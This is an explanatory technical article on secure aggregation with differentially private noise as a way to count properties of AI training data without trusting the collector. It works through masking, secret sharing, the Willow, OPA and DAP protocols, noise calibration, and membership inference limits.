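# Collecting Statistics About AI Training Data Without a Trusted Aggregator: Secure Aggregation with Differentially Private Noise

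## Why would contributors need protection from the party that counts their data?

Secure aggregation with differentially private noise computes totals over data held by many people or organisations, without any of them handing the data over. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals to a server only the sum of many inputs. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published figure can reveal about any one person, usually met by adding random noise to the figure. An AI developer might want such totals to learn what its training data contain, and an auditor might want them to check what the developer says about those data.

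Suppose 10,000 contributors (people, devices or organisations that hold data used to train an AI model) are each asked whether their data includes medical records. The developer wants to know how many answer yes, but it cannot check the raw data because contributors kept that on their own machines and sent only adjustments to the model. Answering yes may also be awkward, since a clinic may have had no right to use the records this way, or a freelancer may have broken a contract.

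### The trusted curator, and how one fails

The simplest way to get the total is for one party to collect all 10,000 answers and add them up. Privacy researchers call this party a trusted curator. It sees everyone's raw data, and everyone relies on it to release only protected results. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists what this trust assumes. The curator will not look at the sensitive data directly or share them with anyone, and no attacker will ever compromise it.

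Some curators have a fair claim to that trust. As *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) explains, the US Census Bureau used this model for the 2020 census. It collected confidential answers under legal authority, stored them, and protected the tables it published. AI companies and their suppliers give contributors much less reason to trust them, and the events of 2026 include examples of most of the ways a curator can fail.

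Mercor is a start-up that supplies training data to firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Between 24 and 30 March 2026, an intruder had access to some of its systems through malware in LiteLLM, a widely used software tool. Mercor confirmed in June, in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), that the intruder had downloaded personal data about the experts who work for it. The exposed material included biometrics and computer screenshots, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), and at least seven class actions followed. Noise in Mercor's published statistics would not have prevented this because, as NIST points out, differential privacy protects the output of a computation, not the raw data on a server.

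Courts can also order a developer to hand over data it stores. On 5 January 2026 a US federal judge, Sidney Stein, upheld orders that OpenAI give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and other news organisations in a copyright case. OpenAI had offered to search the conversations itself and produce those involving the plaintiffs, but a magistrate judge had refused, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The conversations were anonymised, and Stein held that the magistrate had adequately weighed users' privacy, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). In March the same magistrate ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These orders covered chat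 logs, not medical records in training data, but a developer that holds 10,000 named answers is exposed to the same kind of order. If it held only a total, it would have no individual answers to produce.

Misuse by the curator is harder to document, since outsiders rarely see it. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). In another privacy suit, OpenAI has argued that the plaintiff consented to a policy under which prompts may go to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). Whoever is right, a contributor protected only by a policy depends on its wording, which the company can usually change.

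So a contributor need not think the developer dishonest to want protection from it. Intruders and courts reach honest curators as well.

### A developer's count and an auditor's count

A developer that collects statistics from its own contributors normally wants the right answer. Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Distributed HDMM*, a protocol for answering many counting questions at once. Their protocol keeps contributors' inputs secret even from a cheating server, but it cannot stop that server from announcing a false result. They consider the protocol well suited to a large company gathering statistics about its customers, because the company needs correct figures for its business and the customers mainly need protection from the company.

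When an outside auditor collects statistics about a developer's data, the developer has a stake in the result. If the developer also runs the server or chooses the contributors, keeping each contribution secret is not enough, because the auditor also needs some reason to believe the total.

Most of the evidence on how the method performs comes from federated learning, in which contributors train a shared model on their own machines and send in only the resulting updates, and from telemetry, the usage statistics that phones and browsers send to their makers. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 22 works that combine cryptography with differential privacy for joint training, and found federated learning to be the main setting. Applying the method to audits of training data is largely an inference from that work, though the two uses are close in one respect. The European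 Union's *tech dispatch federated learning* (2025) already lists statistical queries about local datasets as a way for a central server to judge data quality, because nobody can check the quality of the whole dataset when each contributor keeps their own data.

### Measuring how much a total gives away

An exact total can reveal a contributor's answer even if nobody sees the individual answers. Suppose the count is 1,200 in May, one contributor leaves, and the count is 1,199 in June. If nothing else changed, anyone who has both figures knows what that contributor answered. This is why noise is added to the total. As *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011) explains, cryptography can ensure that a computation leaks nothing beyond its result, but no implementation can prevent a leak from the result itself.

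Differential privacy states how much noise is enough. Let x and x′ be two sets of answers that differ in one contributor's answer, and let M be the randomised procedure that turns answers into a published figure. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε caps the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the cap fails. Smaller values of either mean more privacy. With ε = 0.53, and ignoring δ, no outcome is more than about 1.7 times as likely under one answer as under the other. If an observer already knows the other 9,999 answers and thinks there is a 10% chance that the last contributor said yes, the published total can raise that estimate to at most about 16%. The definition does not stop the observer from learning about contributors in general.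 If the total is near 10,000, anyone can infer that each contributor probably said yes.

How much noise this takes depends on the sensitivity of the statistic, written Δ, which is the most that one contributor's data can change it. For a count of yes answers Δ is 1. The standard recipe for the noise is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

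σ² = Δ² / 2ρ.

Here ρ is the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant that Bun and Steinke (2016) defined in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. Their definition is based on the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the observed output under x and under x′. A loss of zero means the output is equally likely under both. Formally, the Rényi divergence of order α between M(x) and M(x′), a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, must be at most ρα for every α above 1. In effect, the privacy loss then behaves like a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, or better, so large losses are possible but their probability falls quickly with their size.

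A guarantee in ρ converts into one in ε and δ:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For the 10,000 contributors, suppose ρ = 0.005 and δ is one in a million. Then ln(1/δ) is 13.8 and √(ρ ln(1/δ)) is 0.263, so ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) is about 0.53. The privacy loss has variance 2ρ = 0.01, so a typical loss is around 0.1. The loss stays below 0.53 in all but one case in a million.

Measuring privacy loss in ρ gives a tighter bound over repeated questions. The ρ values add, so ten questions at ρ = 0.005 each come to ρ = 0.05, which converts to an ε of about 1.7 at the same δ. Adding ten ε's of 0.53 would give 5.3 for the same noise. Reworking the published numbers afterwards cannot weaken the guarantee, but it is weaker for groups. Bun and Steinke prove that ρ is multiplied by k² for a group of k contributors, so a firm behind ten of the 10,000 accounts has ρ = 0.5 on each question.

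### What the other parties might do

A protocol's privacy also depends on how the people running it behave. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. For example, a semi-honest developer runs the published software but keeps every message to study later. A malicious party can deviate from the protocol in any way, such as by sending false inputs, altering its messages to other parties, or misreporting the result.

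Parties collude when they pool what they know. The standard worry is a developer that runs the server and colludes with some of the contributors. Those contributors can tell the developer their answers, which it then subtracts from the total. If 9,999 of 10,000 contributors did so, an exact total would reveal the last one's answer. Beimel and colleagues therefore define differential privacy for a protocol in terms of everything a coalition of up to t parties sees, which includes their own inputs, their random choices and all the messages they received, as well as the published figure.

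### Noise from the curator or from every contributor

In the central model of differential privacy, a trusted curator collects the true answers and adds noise once, to the total. At ρ = 0.005, the variance is 1/(2ρ) = 100, so the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If 1,200 contributors answered yes, the published figure will fall between 1,180 and 1,220 about 95% of the time. That is as useful as the exact count for nearly any purpose a developer or auditor might have.

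The local model has no curator. Each contributor adds enough noise to its own answer that the noisy answer could safely be made public. The developer then adds up the 10,000 noisy answers. Changing one contributor's answer from no to yes changes its report by 1, so the formula gives the same standard deviation as before, 10, but the noise is now added to every report. As *Multi-Central Differential Privacy* (2020) explains, each person has to distort their own data about as much as a curator would distort everyone's sum, and the variances of these distortions add. Ten thousand variances of 100 add up to 1,000,000, so the total has a standard deviation of 1,000. With 1,200 true yes answers, the developer could easily get a negative total.

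In the local model, randomised response is a better way to hide a yes-or-no answer than adding Gaussian noise. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it for surveys in 1965. Each respondent answers truthfully only with some set probability. In the version that suits this case, a contributor tells the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise gives the opposite answer. For ε = 0.53, the chance of a true answer is 63% and the chance of a false one is 37%. The developer knows these odds and can correct for them. With 1,200 true yes answers, it would expect to receive about 4,000 and would estimate the true count from the number received. The received count has a standard deviation of only about 48, but the correction divides by the difference between 63% and 37%, which raises the standard deviation of the estimate to about 186.

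That narrows the gap to the curator's error of 10 without closing it, and the comparison slightly favours randomised response. Both procedures satisfy ε = 0.53 with δ at one in a million, but their values of ρ differ. By a bound of Bun and Steinke, a procedure with ε-differential privacy and no δ has ρ of at most ε²/2, here about 0.14. That is 28 times the 0.005 in the Gaussian case, and the difference matters as soon as the developer asks a second question. If randomised response has to keep to ρ = 0.005, its error returns to about 1,000. A curator allowed the higher ρ could also do better, by adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε, as Beimel and colleagues describe, which would have a standard deviation of about 2.7.

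| Standard deviation of the total, 10,000 contributors | Curator adds noise once | Every contributor randomises in full |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.005 | 10 | 1,000 |
| ε = 0.53 with δ = 0 (ρ about 0.14) | 2.7 | 186 |

In both rows, the local error is about 70 to 100 times the curator's. The ratio grows with the number of contributors, n, because the local error grows with n and the curator's does not. *Clustering Algorithms for the Centralized and Local Models* (2017) gives the local error for a count as proportional to √n/ε. In this example √n/ε is 189, close to the 186 above. Beimel and colleagues proved that no local protocol can get the error below the order of √n/ε when each contributor sends a single message. Further rounds of messages help, but the number of rounds needed for a constant error grows almost as fast as √n.

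How much the local model's error matters depends on how common the thing being counted is. As a share of all contributors, the error shrinks as n grows: with a million contributors, randomised response at ε = 0.53 has a standard deviation of about 1,860, or 0.2% of them. That is accurate enough if half of them hold medical records, but if only 500 do, the noise hides a count that a curator could still detect. Apple used the local model to estimate the popularity of emojis, and NIST notes that the results were useful only for the most popular ones. Capano and colleagues cite a telemetry system at Google that collected billions of reports under local differential privacy and still missed a signal common to a million users. This is a problem for audits because auditors will often be looking for something rare.

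Beimel and colleagues prove the √n barrier for parties with unlimited computing power, but they point out that it no longer applies if the protocol may rely on encryption that nobody can feasibly break. Contributors can then send reports that the server can add up but cannot read individually. Because only the sum is revealed, only the sum needs enough noise, and the contributors can split that noise among themselves in shares too small to protect any of them alone. *Infinitely Divisible Noise in the Low Privacy Regime* (2021) describes the goal as the accuracy of the central model without a trusted aggregator. In simulations with 1,000 contributors, Sedimo and colleagues' protocol matched the central model's error when they assumed that no contributor was corrupt, and nearly matched it when they allowed for 5%. The local model's error was roughly ten times as large. For the medical-records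 question, the aim is a total with a standard deviation near 10, computed by a developer that never sees anyone's answer.

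## How can a server learn a total without seeing any single report?

Contributors can disguise their answers with random numbers that cancel out when the server adds up the disguised answers. Suppose three contributors, Ana, Ben and Cleo, answer the medical-records question with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Ana and Cleo hold medical records and Ben does not, so the true total is 2.

All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count and 120 becomes 20. A negative number goes up by 100 until it is no longer negative, so −136 becomes 64. Before answering, each pair of contributors privately agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. Ana and Ben draw 37, Ana and Cleo draw 82, and Ben and Cleo draw 55. In each pair, the person whose name comes first alphabetically adds the mask to their answer, and the other subtracts it.

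| Contributor | True answer | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | +37 +82 | 20 |
| Ben | 0 | −37 +55 | 18 |
| Cleo | 1 | −82 −55 | 64 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 102, which becomes 2 |

Each mask enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks vanish and the answers remain.

The server can learn only the total from the three numbers. If Ben had said yes instead of Ana, and the two had drawn 38 instead of 37, the server would have received exactly the same numbers. Since 37 and 38 were equally likely, the numbers are no evidence either way. The same is true of any other set of answers that adds up to 2. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) states as a lemma that the masked values look uniformly random apart from having the right sum.

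The modulus has to be larger than the largest possible total, or the total itself wraps around. For 10,000 yes-or-no answers it must be at least 10,001.

### Agreeing on masks through the server

Bonawitz and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted to train a model on text messages without collecting them. Their contributors were phones, which usually cannot contact each other directly. Every message between two phones therefore goes through the server, which must not learn the masks. The reports were also long, because a model update can contain millions of numbers and each needs its own mask. An audit with many questions has the same problem on a smaller scale.

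Diffie–Hellman key agreement lets two people settle on a secret while someone else reads all their messages. In a toy version, everyone knows the prime 23 and the base 5. Ana picks a secret number, 6, and publishes 5⁶ mod 23, which is 8. Ben picks 7 and publishes 5⁷ mod 23, which is 17. Ana raises Ben's public number to the power of her secret and gets 17⁶ mod 23 = 12. Ben does the same with Ana's public number and his secret and gets 8⁷ mod 23 = 12. The server has seen 8 and 17 but not 6, 7 or 12. With numbers this small, it could find the secrets by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a feasible way to find them.

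Ana and Ben then use the shared secret as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a short seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. Both get the same list, so they have a mask for every entry in their reports without sending any masks. Each contributor publishes only one public key but can derive a different secret with every other contributor. Among 10,000 contributors, that makes about 50 million shared secrets, one for each pair. Privacy now depends on the encryption being infeasible to break.

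### When a contributor disappears

Suppose Cleo's phone loses its connection after the masks are settled but before it sends anything. The server adds 20 and 18 and gets 38. The right total for Ana and Ben is 1, but the sum still includes the masks they shared with Cleo, 82 and 55. The server could ask Ana and Ben for those two masks. If Ben then disappeared before replying, the server would need another round of requests, and Bonawitz and colleagues point out that this could go on for as many rounds as there are contributors.

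In their solution, contributors leave pieces of their secret keys with each other in advance, using a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose any two of three people should be able to recover the secret 42. The owner picks a random slope, say 17, and draws the line f(x) = 42 + 17x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 101. The three people receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. Any two of them can reconstruct the line. For example, the first two people can calculate the slope as 76 − 59 = 17 and the secret as 59 − 17 = 42. One person alone learns nothing, because for every possible secret there is exactly one line that passes through it and that person's point. For a threshold of t people, the owner uses a random polynomial of degree t − 1 instead of a line. Any t people can then recover the secret, but t − 1 people learn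 nothing about it.

Each contributor splits their secret key this way, encrypts each share for its recipient, and sends the shares through the server. If Cleo drops out, any t of the remaining contributors can send the server their shares of Cleo's key. The server rebuilds the key, works out the masks 82 and 55, and removes them. This still works if a few more contributors drop out.

But Cleo's phone may only have been slow. If the number 64 arrives after the server has rebuilt the key, the server can calculate 64 + 82 + 55 = 201, which becomes 1, Cleo's answer. A malicious server could learn the answer without any delay by falsely declaring Cleo absent.

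Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every contributor add a second mask, which they share with nobody. Contributor u picks a private seed b_u, and the number they send becomes

y_u = x_u + PRG(b_u) + Σ PRG(s_uv) − Σ PRG(s_vu) (mod R).

Here x_u is the true answer, PRG is the pseudorandom generator and R is the modulus. The first sum runs over the partners whose masks u adds, and the second over those whose masks u subtracts. If Cleo's private mask is 29, Cleo sends 93 instead of 64. A server that has rebuilt Cleo's key can remove the partner masks and get 30, but this is the answer plus 29, so it reveals nothing about the answer itself.

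Contributors also split the private seed b_u into shares among themselves, as they do the key. At the end, the server has to declare each contributor present or absent. The others then send it their shares of the seed for each contributor declared present, and their shares of the key for each one declared absent. These shares let the server remove every mask from the total. Because an honest contributor never sends both kinds of share for the same person, the server cannot remove all the masks from any single report.

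A full run looks like this for a contributor:

1. Publish the public keys.
2. Send encrypted shares of the secret key and the private seed to everyone else, through the server.
3. Send the masked report.
4. If the server may be malicious, sign the list of those it says are present.
5. Send the shares that the server needs to remove the remaining masks.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold t is the number of shares needed to rebuild a secret. If t is too low, a server colluding with a few contributors can rebuild every secret. If t is too high, a modest number of dropouts leaves too few shares, and the server can't compute the total.

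Bonawitz and colleagues prove that the protocol is private against a semi-honest server as long as fewer than t contributors collude with it. A malicious server is harder to deal with because it can tell different contributors different things. For example, it might tell half of them that Cleo is present and the other half that Cleo is absent, and so collect both kinds of shares. To prevent this, contributors sign the list they received and release nothing until they have seen that at least t people signed the same list.

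The condition they prove for this case is

2t > n + n_C,

where n is the number of contributors and n_C the number who collude with the server. A counting argument shows where it comes from. To get two different lists accepted, the server needs t signatures on each, or 2t in all. The n − n_C honest contributors sign only once. The colluders can sign both lists, which adds 2n_C, so the most the server can collect is n + n_C.

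The paper derives two settings from these results and gives them for both semi-honest and malicious servers, although the semi-honest proof alone would allow a lower threshold. The signatures are also necessary if the server is malicious.

| Who may be working against a contributor | Threshold t | With 10,000 contributors | Dropouts it survives | Honest answers in the total, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
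| The server alone | ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 | 5,001 | 4,999 | 5,001 |
| The server and fewer than a third of contributors | ⌊2n/3⌋ + 1 | 6,667 | 3,333 | 3,334 |

The last column matters to each contributor because it gives the size of the group in which their answer is hidden. In the second setting, a malicious server can declare 3,333 honest contributors absent and subtract the answers of its 3,333 colluders, which leaves a total over the other 3,334.

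The guarantee against a malicious server also requires a public key infrastructure, a directory where contributors can look up which signing keys belong to real participants. Without one, the server could pose to Cleo as every other participant and receive all of Cleo's shares.

### The cost of pairing everyone with everyone

Bonawitz and colleagues tested a prototype of the semi-honest version. With 1,000 contributors and reports of 100,000 numbers each, the server needed 4.9 seconds of computing when nobody dropped out and almost seven minutes when 30% did. Dropouts add time because the server has to regenerate a mask for every pair of an absent and a present contributor. In a test across distant data centres with almost no dropouts, 1,000 contributors finished in 28 seconds, and each sent and received 1.15 megabytes.

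The protocol adds a modest amount of traffic when reports are long. With 1,024 contributors each sending about a million 16-bit numbers, the traffic is 1.73 times that of sending the data openly. When reports are short, keys and shares make up nearly all of the traffic, and their number grows with the number of contributors. By the paper's formula, if 10,000 contributors answered a single yes-or-no question, each would have to exchange about 2.2 megabytes to deliver one bit.

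Most of those pairings are unnecessary. In *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020) gave each contributor a number of partners that grows only with the logarithm of n. Partners exchange masks and hold each other's shares. In graph theory terms, this scheme replaces the complete graph, in which a line joins every pair of points, with a sparse one.

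However, the sparse graph must be connected. If four contributors are paired only as Ana with Ben and Cleo with Dan, Ana's and Ben's masks cancel each other, and the server can learn their joint total separately from the other two. The same thing can happen in a large group if colluders and dropouts are the only links between two clusters. A malicious server that knows who is paired with whom could also split the graph deliberately by choosing which contributors to treat as dropouts. Bonawitz and colleagues had already recognized this danger when they left the sparse-graph improvement to others.

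Bell and colleagues calculated that with 10,000 contributors, each needs to communicate with only 3% of the others, or about 300 people. Each contributor can then be sure that the server sees their answer only in a sum with at least 5,000 others, even if 5% of contributors are corrupt and another 5% drop out. The number of pairs falls from 50 million to 1.5 million. If the earlier traffic formula carries over with 300 partners in place of 9,999, a contributor would exchange about 67 kilobytes instead of 2.2 megabytes. The reduction is larger against a semi-honest server, where a billion contributors could take part with the same workload per person as a thousand in the 2017 protocol.

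In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. The 2017 protocol can tolerate collusion by nearly a third of contributors, compared with 5% in this example. The 10,000-person figures also hold only in what Bell and colleagues call the semi-malicious setting. In protocols of this family, the server must behave honestly while it distributes the keys, unless contributors have a public key infrastructure.

### One message from each contributor

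Contributors still have to wait with sparse pairing. They cannot exchange masks until they know their partners, and they must stay available until the server has asked for the last shares. If ten contributors come online every second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and some of the first will have gone by the time the last arrive. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Willow* to argue for a different design. The secrets also work for only one sum, so an auditor with a new question next month would have to start again. Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023) designed *Flamingo* to remove this drawback.

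In Willow each contributor sends one message and can then leave. A small committee, which may consist of other contributors, helps the server decrypt the sum. Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's answers of 1, 0 and 1 show the principle, again modulo 100. Each picks a random key and adds it to their answer:

- Ana picks 37 and sends 38.
- Ben picks 82 and sends 82.
- Cleo picks 55 and sends 56.

Each of them also encrypts their key so that only the committee can decrypt it, and sends it to the server in the same message. The server adds up the disguised answers and gets 176, which becomes 76. It also adds up the encrypted keys. The encryption is additively homomorphic, which means that adding two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. The committee decrypts only this sum, not any individual key, and gets 174, which becomes 74. The server subtracts 74 from 76 to get the total, 2.

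The real protocol uses lattice-based encryption instead of adding a random key. A short key can then protect a report of any length, so the committee does the same amount of work for a thousand questions as for one. No committee member can decrypt anything alone, because each holds only a piece of the decryption key. Members also hold Shamir shares of each other's pieces, so the committee can finish even if some members drop out.

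A contributor who colludes with the server could attack the scheme as described so far. Suppose the server shows Ana's encrypted key to Ben. Ben cannot read it, but he can turn it into an encryption of its negative, −37, and submit that as his own key. The committee then decrypts 37 − 37 + 55 = 55, which is Cleo's key, and the server can read Cleo's answer. To prevent this, every contributor has to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sender knows the key without revealing it. Ben cannot produce this proof because he does not know the number he submitted.

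In a simpler attack, a malicious server sends the committee only Cleo's encrypted key and calls it the sum. Willow uses a second group, the verifiers, to stop this. The server gives them a tree of short commitments, which are values that fix a number without disclosing it. Each leaf stands for one contributor's encrypted key, each higher node for the sum of the two below it, and the root for the sum that the committee will decrypt. The verifiers check the proofs, the additions, and that no contributor appears twice. The committee decrypts nothing without their signatures. The tree contains no private information, so anyone can do these checks.

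Bell-Clark and colleagues require more than half of the decryption committee to be honest and, if the server may be malicious, more than half of the verifiers too. If the same people do both jobs, the two corrupt fractions must add up to less than one half. Any number of ordinary contributors may be corrupt. The server can still leave honest contributors out of the sum, which no protocol can prevent when each contributor sends only one message and nobody knows in advance who will take part.

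In the paper's measurements, a contributor with a report of 1,000 numbers uploaded 53 kilobytes and spent under two seconds computing the proof. The server needed up to 407 milliseconds to check each proof, compared with about 2.5 milliseconds per contributor for all of Flamingo's server work. Checking proofs from 10,000 contributors at that rate would take a little over an hour on one processor core, but the server can check each proof as it arrives and spread the work over many machines. At the paper's cloud prices, a million contributors would cost less than 50 cents.

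The verifiers have more work relative to their resources, since together they must check every contributor's proof. *WillowFold* (2026), by Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, reduces this work by having the server build one proof that covers the whole aggregation and extend it as reports arrive. For 8 million contributors, the proof is under 60 kilobytes, and a committee member can check it in less than a second. The corresponding data in Willow, at about 1.5 kilobytes per contributor, would total roughly 12 gigabytes. Hafezi and colleagues also found a gap in Willow's security proof. The zero-knowledge proofs need a stronger property than the original paper required, which is that seeing other people's proofs does not help anyone forge a new one. Without this property, the argument that Willow prevents Ben's attack fails.

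*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) reduced each committee member's part to one message as well. Each contributor masks its report with numbers generated from a seed and sends encrypted Shamir shares of the seed to the committee through the server. Because Shamir shares can be added, each committee member can add up the shares it holds to get a share of the sum of the seeds. It sends that one number to the server, which combines the members' shares to reconstruct the summed seed. Unusually, the generator turns the summed seed into the sum of all the masks, up to small errors that rounding removes. The server then subtracts this sum from the total of the masked reports to get the total of the original reports.

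OPA's committee needs no setup and keeps no records, so a different committee can serve each time, but this requires that corrupt and absent members together make up less than a third of the committee. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou calculate that the chance of exceeding this limit is at most about 1 in 20,000 for a committee of 50 drawn at random from a population in which 1% are corrupt, with another 1% of members dropping out. To protect against a malicious server, they use the same counting argument as the 2017 protocol, with committee members in place of contributors. OPA's server took 0.31 seconds to compute a total for 1,000 contributors. Willow's server took far longer, but it spent nearly all of that time checking the contributors' proofs, so the two figures measure different work.

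*TACITA* (2025), by Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues, criticises both protocols for letting the server manipulate what goes into the sum, so that they offer differential privacy at best. For example, a server could keep Cleo's report and replace all the others with encryptions of zero, and the "total" would be Cleo's answer. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou also describe this attack and say that contributors can stop it by signing their messages. TACITA also relies on signatures. Signatures help only if someone can tell which keys belong to real contributors, so both remedies bring back the public key infrastructure that Willow was designed to spare contributors. Bell-Clark and colleagues accept the risk so that anyone can join at any time, and suggest differential privacy to limit the damage. A developer that already has contracts and accounts with its contributors might find a directory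 of keys easy to set up, but a directory run by the developer would not protect contributors from the developer itself.

The amount of work committees must do is still decreasing. *Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) keeps each committee's traffic with the server constant, regardless of the number of contributors or the length of their reports. With 1,024 contributors, the server sends the committee less than a hundredth of the data that Flamingo and Willow require.

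### Splitting each report between servers

A second server can take the place of the committee. In the Willow example, Ana disguised an answer of 1 by adding 37. She could instead send the disguised answer, 38, to one server and the key, 37, to another, and Ben and Cleo could do the same. Keeping only the last two digits of each sum, the first server adds 38, 82 and 56 to get 76, and the second adds 37, 82 and 55 to get 74. The difference, 2, is the total. Each server has seen only random-looking numbers, but if the two share the individual numbers they received, they can read every answer.

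Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh built the Prio system on this principle in 2017, and Apple and Mozilla are among those that have deployed it. Contributors split their reports among two or more servers, and the reports stay private as long as at least one server does not collude with the rest. Each contributor also attaches a proof, split the same way, that the hidden answer is a permitted value, such as 0 or 1. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that their protocol could not check this.

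The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, is writing a common specification for such systems, called the *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), or DAP. DAP uses exactly two servers, a leader and a helper. Each contributor uploads a report containing one share for each server. The servers check the report together, and each adds its share to a running total. A third party, the collector, receives one summed share from each server and combines them. As long as one of the two servers follows the protocol, neither can read any contributor's answer.

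DAP is not yet a standard. The latest draft, the twentieth, is dated 21 October 2026. The working group has reached consensus on it, but the draft needs another revision and is waiting for a document it refers to. The group originally planned to submit DAP for approval in December 2023.

Contributors do the least work in this design, and none of them can delay the count by dropping out. The difficulty is finding someone to run the second server. Bell-Clark and colleagues note that in systems like Prio both servers must receive and process data in proportion to all the reports, so the second operator needs considerable resources as well as independence. As a compromise, they suggest that a single outside organisation take the role of Willow's committee, where its work would not depend on the length of the reports. A second operator may be easier to find for an audit than for most applications,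 because an audit already involves a second organisation. If the developer runs one server and the auditor runs the other, a contributor has to trust only one of them.

### One promise, different conditions

Each of these protocols is designed to give the server the exact sum of the reports from the contributors who took part, and nothing more about those reports. The masks, keys and shares cancel completely, so if 1,200 participants said yes, the server gets 1,200. Exact totals can still expose one person's answer, so they need noise as well. The sum also covers only the people who took part. If reports arrive from 9,000 of 10,000 people, the total gives no information about the other 1,000, and a malicious server may have influenced which 1,000 those were.

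| Protocol | Who must stay honest | Messages each contributor sends | What happens on dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues | More than two-thirds of contributors, if a malicious server colludes with the rest | Four, or five against a malicious server | The others supply shares to remove the leftover masks; the count fails if fewer than t remain |
| Bell and colleagues | 95% of contributors in the 10,000-person example | Several, but to far fewer partners | As above, among partners; the example allows for 5% |
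| Willow | More than half of the decryption committee, and of the verifiers if the server is malicious | One | The total omits missing contributors; the committee can replace some missing members |
| OPA | More than two-thirds of the committee must be both honest and present | One | The total omits missing contributors; absent committee members count towards the one-third limit |
| DAP | One of the two servers | One | The total omits missing contributors; if either server stops, there is no total |

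## How do many small amounts of noise protect everyone?

Secure aggregation gives the developer an exact total, and comparing two exact totals can expose one person's answer, as when the count falls from 1,200 to 1,199 after one contributor leaves. Even if no one leaves, a malicious server can run the count twice and declare Cleo absent the second time.

Noise prevents this. If each total includes a curator's noise at ρ = 0.005, with a standard deviation of 10, the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of about 14. A difference of 1 is only 0.25% more likely if Cleo said yes than if Cleo said no. Even a difference of 20 is only about 10% more likely.

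Secure aggregation, however, has no curator to add the noise. The developer is the first to see the total, so it must already contain the noise.

### Other people's answers as noise

Without added noise, the other contributors' answers may still hide Cleo's, but this guarantee is strictly weaker than differential privacy, according to *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023). Developers often use secure aggregation instead of differential privacy, and the paper gives the usual reasons. Secure aggregation doesn't reduce accuracy and takes little computing time. Someone who learns a secret from the total is also unlikely to know whose it is without background knowledge.

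The argument partly holds for a single count. Suppose the developer knows only that each contributor has a 12% chance of holding medical records, independently of the others. The total of the other 9,999 answers then has a standard deviation of about 32, more than three times that of the curator's noise. But if the server repeats the count without Cleo, those 9,999 answers are the same in both totals and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. The protection also shrinks with every answer the developer already knows, and it is weak for rare attributes. If each contributor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of saying yes, the standard deviation is only about 2.

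For longer reports, the protection can fail after a single total. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested this in federated learning in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*. A membership inference attack is an attempt to learn whether particular data went into a result. It often works because a result fits the data behind it slightly better than other data. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), for example, measures leakage by checking how closely each donor's data match a published summary. In Ngo and colleagues' version, the server has two model updates that a contributor might have sent and must use the total to guess which one was sent.

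Their server followed the protocol and saw only one round of training. It simulated 25,000 updates to learn what the sum of the other contributors' updates usually looks like, then checked which of the two candidates left a more plausible remainder. The researchers picked the pair of candidates that would be easiest to tell apart, because differential privacy has to hold for every pair. Each round had between 60 and 90 contributors. With a 210-parameter model trained on census records, the server could hold both kinds of error to 0.5% at once. By the standard the researchers cite, error rates of 7% already count as no privacy. Going from 60 contributors to 90 barely improved privacy, and a model with 7,850 parameters gave less privacy than the small one.

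The reason is that a long report gives the server many clues at once. Let d be the number of values in each report and n the number of other contributors. Ngo and colleagues estimate that the gap between the two most distinguishable reports, in standard deviations of the others' sum, is at least about

2√(d/n).

This comes to about 3 for the 210-parameter model with 90 contributors, and about 19 for the larger model. For one question to 10,000 contributors it is 0.02, so the result is no evidence against relying on other people's answers for a single count. With 10,000 questions it would be 2. Asking the questions in smaller batches would not help, because the losses from the batches add up.

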